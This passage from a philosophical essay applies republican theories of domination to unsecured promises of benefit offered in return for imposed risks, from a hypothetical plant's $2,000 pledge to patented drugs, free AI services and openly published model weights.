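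A constraint against domination would also rule out many secured payments, since an owner who has signed a contract can still double production. The premise therefore allows too many secured payments if non-domination is a constraint, and the word "only" is too strong if non-domination is a goal.

Pettit's goal is also a goal for the state. A government that decides whether to license the plant can weigh the residents' freedom against their income, and the residents can hold it to account for the result. If the owner decides for them how much their freedom is worth, she gains more power over them. So even on the middle view, the owner should not decide how much the residents' dependence counts against the benefit.

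### What a charge for dependence would do

Suppose the owner offers the residents either a contract for $1,500, which they are certain to receive, or a promise of $2,000 without a contract, which she has a 90 per cent chance of keeping. The promise has an expected value of $1,800, so someone who discounts it only for the risk of nonpayment prefers it by $300. Subtracting more than $300 for the residents' dependence on her would make the contract the better choice.

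The charge can also change whether the promise covers the expected loss of $1,000. A charge of $500 makes the promise worse than the contract but still leaves it worth $1,300, more than the loss. The promise would fail to justify the risk by itself only if the charge exceeded $800.

| Position | Value of the certain $1,500 | Value of the unsecured $2,000 | Better offer | Does the promise cover the $1,000 loss? |
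|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict view | $1,500 | $0 | Contract | No |
| Middle view, $200 charge | $1,500 | $1,600 | Promise | Yes |
| Middle view, $500 charge | $1,500 | $1,300 | Contract | Yes |
| Middle view, $900 charge | $1,500 | $900 | Contract | No |
| Discounting view | $1,500 | $1,800 | Promise | Yes |

If the owner were certain to keep her promise, it would be worth $2,000 before the charge, and the $1,500 contract would be better only if the charge exceeded $500. Republicans who admire the argument about the kindly master but would still choose the $2,000 accept that money can outweigh this sort of dependence, at least when it is limited to one payment.

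### Where could the charge come from?

A deduction for dependence must not count the same thing twice. Anyone who discounts the promise carefully has already lowered its value for the chance of default, for the anxiety this causes and for anything the residents must do to stay in the owner's favour. Only Pettit's concern about power remains, and it doesn't depend on probability. So one way to check a proposed deduction is to see whether it disappears as the chance of the promise being kept approaches 100 per cent. If it does, it was a deduction for risk, which has already been counted.

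Pettit doesn't put a dollar value on this concern, but a resident could try to by comparing two payments with the same chance of default. Suppose she would exchange the $2,000 promise for an enforceable claim to $1,900, and the only risk to either payment is a 10 per cent chance of insolvency. She is giving up a 90 per cent chance of another $100, so she values her independence from the owner at about $90 or more. If $1,900 is the least she would accept, she values it at exactly $90.

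This method keeps her dislike of risk out of the figure, but it measures her feelings about the owner rather than the owner's power. Her neighbour, who went to school with the owner and trusts the owner completely, might give up nothing, while someone with an old grudge might give up half the money. On Pettit's theory, all three are equally in the owner's power. People who have spent their lives deferring to the owner's family might give up the least.

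A more objective method would look at the relationship itself. Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, judges how bad domination is by how hard it is to leave, the extent of the power to interfere, and the range and importance of the choices that power covers. We can often use these standards to say that one arrangement is more dominating than another, but we can't use them to work out how large a benefit, in dollars, would outweigh a given degree of dependence.

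Looking only at one resident's situation may also understate the harm, because her dependence affects other people. McBride notes that Pettit regards non-domination as a common good that a community's members have to produce together. If half the town stays quiet for fear of losing the money, a petition against the second chimney may fail, and people who never wanted the money will live with the smoke. Each quiet resident might reasonably think that $2,000 was worth her own silence, even though their combined silence did the town more harm than the money did good.

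We often don't need to know the exact charge for dependence. If a lawyer can draft a contract for $20,000 and the plant has 5,000 neighbours, security costs each neighbour $4. Anyone who values avoiding dependence at more than $4 should want the contract. The size of the charge matters when security is expensive, or when the owner will bind herself only to a much smaller sum.

### Does the charge grow with the benefit?

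If the charge for dependence is a fixed sum, a large enough benefit will always outweigh it. A 90 per cent chance of $20,000 is worth $18,000, so a charge of $500 would hardly matter. But the charge may rise with the benefit, because people will do more to keep $20,000 than to keep $2,000. A resident who would risk $2,000 by signing a petition might keep quiet to protect $20,000, and then also agree to a third chimney. The charge could in principle grow faster than the benefit.

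Lazar gives an example of a very large benefit. A group of bankers have high salaries and are very hard to sack, but their boss decides how to divide a pot of money for Christmas bonuses. To impress him, they dress like him, laugh at his jokes, vote as he votes and work unpaid hours. If he were a sadist, he could get them to do almost anything. Lazar is inclined to say that the boss dominates them, but that we shouldn't care very much, because they want the bonuses but don't need them, and could stop competing for them.

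Other philosophers would not call this domination. Tom O'Shea thinks it would be "too lax" to count the power to deny people things they merely want. Christopher McCammon worries about "cheap" domination, as when the owner of the only swimming pool for a hundred miles can ask small favours of his neighbours. Pettit makes a similar exception to his eyeball test in a footnote to the 2026 paper, where he sets aside people who defer to someone because they hope for affection or patronage.

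How much this dependence counts against a benefit should therefore be decided more by people's need for the benefit than by its size. A discretionary $2,000 may give the owner more power over someone who is behind on her rent than $200,000 gives the boss over a banker. This makes large pledges to the poor harder to defend, because they may create the most dependence even though they also do the most good. But if the owner has to pay either every resident or none, she has less leverage over each of them, and a large payment is more likely to outweigh the remaining dependence.

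### When people prefer the larger gamble

Suppose that one resident owes $1,800 in rent and will lose her home unless she pays all of it. The certain $1,500 would not be enough, while the promise gives her a 90 per cent chance of keeping the flat. She understands the odds and prefers the promise. On the strict view, the promise still counts for nothing, and the $1,500 can justify the risk even though she would lose her home.

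A republican has two reasons to be cautious about the tenant's preference for the promise. Pettit holds that people can't free themselves by changing what they want, so wanting the promise doesn't make her less dependent on the owner. He also wants welfare laws to prevent others from using people's poverty to extract contracts that will probably leave them dominated. If the tenant weren't about to lose her home, she might have preferred the contract.

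Both points are fair, but neither helps her pay the rent. Her preference can't show that she is free, but it is good evidence of what would make her life go better. If the state does nothing about her poverty, a rule that took away the promise would protect her from the owner but leave her subject to her landlord's power.

The tenant's preference carries less weight for her neighbours. The owner will expose everyone, so the payment and the risk come together and nobody can decline them. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit distinguishes an offer people can refuse, which adds an option, from one they can't refuse, which reduces their freedom as a penalty would, even if they welcome it. The tenant may welcome the arrangement, but her choice can't bind a neighbour who would rather have had no plant and no payment.

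The owner could avoid much of this conflict by dividing the payment. If she contracts to pay $1,000 and promises another $1,000, with a 90 per cent chance of paying it, the package is worth $1,900 on average. The tenant has the same chance of saving her home as before, and she still has $1,000 if the owner breaks the promise. The secured half covers the expected loss, so it might justify the risk even on the strict view, while the owner keeps her discretion over the half that is more like a gift. An owner who means to pay $2,000 would pay no more than she already intended, so it would be reasonable to ask why she offered the tenant only the two original options.

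### When nobody can secure the benefit in time

Sometimes an enforceable contract is possible but takes time to set up. Suppose it would take four years, and the plant's risk and the promise of $2,000 both recur every year. The promise is worth $1,800 a year, or $800 more than the expected loss. If the plant opened at once, the average resident would still gain $300 a year, or $1,200 over the four years, after subtracting $500 a year for dependence. On the strict view, the plant would have to stay closed until the contract was in place.

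A short period of dependence also seems less serious than a long one. Kolodny counts being only episodic as a point in an unequal relationship's favour. But people can use this argument to defend arrangements that never end. Lazar describes a common defence of low pay in American fast-food restaurants, that the staff are students and teenagers who will soon move on to better jobs. Many of them don't, and nobody can tell how long a particular worker will stay. The plant's owner has a reason to let the four years become eight, since she keeps her discretion for as long as the drafting continues.

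The residents could guard against this with a licence that expired after four years unless the scheme was ready. They could also ask the owner to pay first. Once $1,500 is in a resident's bank account, the owner can't withdraw it, and no court has to enforce anything. Advance payment gives residents most of the protection of a contract, though it doesn't help with payments that fall due later.

In other cases nobody can guarantee the benefit. A doctor wants to open a fever ward in a village that has no working court and little government. The ward will slightly raise every villager's chance of infection. In return, she promises to treat any who fall ill, although her employer could recall her and she could leave. If unsecured benefits counted for nothing, her promise could not help justify the ward, and she would have to send her patients away unless something else justified it. Few people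 would accept that conclusion, and most of the villagers probably wouldn't either.

Republicans could revise the premise so that it applies only where security is reasonably available. They could also ask the doctor to give the villagers some control over the ward, for example by agreeing to close it if they vote to, though without a court this would be another unenforceable promise. With either change, they would give up the claim that an unsecured benefit can never help. The first change would also be easy to abuse, because anyone who prefers to avoid a commitment could say that binding herself is impractical. The person who imposes the risk should have to show that she has tried to bind herself, which a doctor in a village without a court could do easily.

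### Promises too small to fight over

A charge for dependence may also be too small to notice when it is applied to each firm separately. Suppose a thousand firms each expose a resident to a one in a million chance of losing $1,000,000 and promise her $2. Each promise has a 90 per cent chance of payment, so it is worth $1.80, against an expected loss of $1. She would be foolish to spend an afternoon worrying about any one firm. Yet together they expose her to about the same risk as the plant and promise her the same $2,000.

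Lazar uses the term micro-domination for cases in which someone else has power over a series of choices that each matter little but together matter a great deal. He takes the term from O'Shea, who gives the example of a psychiatric patient whose nurses decide when she may use the phone and whom she may spend time with. Each decision is too minor to complain about, but living under all of them is stifling. Lazar adds the example of a factory manager who decides each week whether a worker gets the most repetitive tasks, which do no lasting harm in a week but will injure her over a career.

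Pettit writes that people may need no protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties. Lazar replies that a reformer who checks a nurse's powers one at a time might approve each one and miss the domination. He recommends looking at whole relationships over time. For the plant, this would mean adding up the owner's decisions about working hours, noise, smoke and late payments before setting a charge, even if each would be too small to count alone.

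The thousand firms are a less clear case. The risks add up, because the resident can lose her $1,000,000 to any of them, but the dependence adds up less easily. No firm can silence her by threatening to keep its $2, whereas one owner with $2,000 might. Lazar's examples mostly involve one person or institution with many small powers. The firms would resemble that only if they acted alike, for instance if they all refused to pay people who had complained about any one of them. A republican should probably worry more about a single company that makes a thousand small decisions about people's lives.

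Small stakes also weaken legal entitlements. A right to $2 may be legally enforceable, but few people will go to court over it. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court found that steep fees for employment tribunals had especially deterred claims for small sums. Lazar likens systems that rely on victims' complaints to a fire alarm, which is no use if nobody thinks the fire is worth reporting. He would add inspections, cheaper and anonymous complaints, and above all a share in decisions for the people they affect. He is writing about workplaces, where staff could vote on a manager's powers without first objecting to a particular order. Residents with seats on a body that supervised the plant could likewise deal with the smoke, the noise and the late payments together.

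### Benefits that nobody promised

People who defend a risky technology often point to benefits that no company has promised, such as cheaper medicines. Suppose the plant makes a drug, and its opening cuts the price from $50 a month to $20. A resident who takes the drug saves $360 a year, or $1,080 over three years, which is slightly more than her expected loss from the plant. Nobody promised her the saving, and she has no claim to it.

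The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. If another manufacturer would have brought the price down a year later, the plant has saved her only $360. Her neighbours who don't take the drug have saved nothing so far, though they may need it one day. These are reasons to estimate the benefit carefully, and a discounter can take all of them into account.

Whether the benefit is discretionary depends on the market. If ten competing firms make the drug and none of them can raise the price alone, the resident doesn't depend on any particular firm's will. Her saving could disappear if the price of an ingredient rose, but that wouldn't be any one firm's choice. Her benefit is therefore neither discretionary nor a secured entitlement. If only secured entitlements counted, it would count for nothing, which is implausible even for a republican. It should count at its value discounted for the risk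 of losing it, with little or no further deduction for dependence.

The resident's position is different if the plant's owner holds a patent on the drug, which normally lets the owner keep competitors out for 20 years from the date of application. The owner can raise the price back to $50, refuse to supply a country, or offer discounts to some patients and not others. Pettit includes the relationship between corporations and consumers among those in which one side may have dominating power. The resident's saving is then as much at the owner's discretion as the $2,000 was, and because she needs the drug and can't just stop buying it, her dependence should count heavily against the benefit.

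The law can reduce that discretion without giving any patient a personal right to the drug. A regulator might cap the price, and many governments can, in some circumstances, license other manufacturers without the patent holder's consent. Competitors can also enter the market once the patent expires. Dependence on the patent holder may therefore count less against the benefit when the patent has five years left than when it has fifteen, although this does little for a patient who needs the drug now.

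The company that imposes the risk often doesn't control the price of the benefit. An AI company might help discover a drug that a pharmaceutical company then patents and sells. The AI company can't raise the price at will, so it isn't relying on its own goodwill when it cites the drug in its defence. But patients still depend on the pharmaceutical company, and the AI company should not count the drug as if everyone who needed it could afford it. If only a quarter of the people exposed to the AI company's risks will ever live where the drug is sold at a price they can afford, the other three-quarters gain very little from it.

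A free AI service that helps a tenant understand her lease may be worth hundreds of dollars to her, but the company that runs it can usually introduce a fee, change what the service will do or withdraw it from her country. A company gives up much of this power if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, under a permissive licence. Anyone with suitable hardware can then keep a copy and run it without the company's permission. But the company also can't take copies back from people who misuse them, so publishing the weights may increase the risk of misuse as well as making the benefit more secure.
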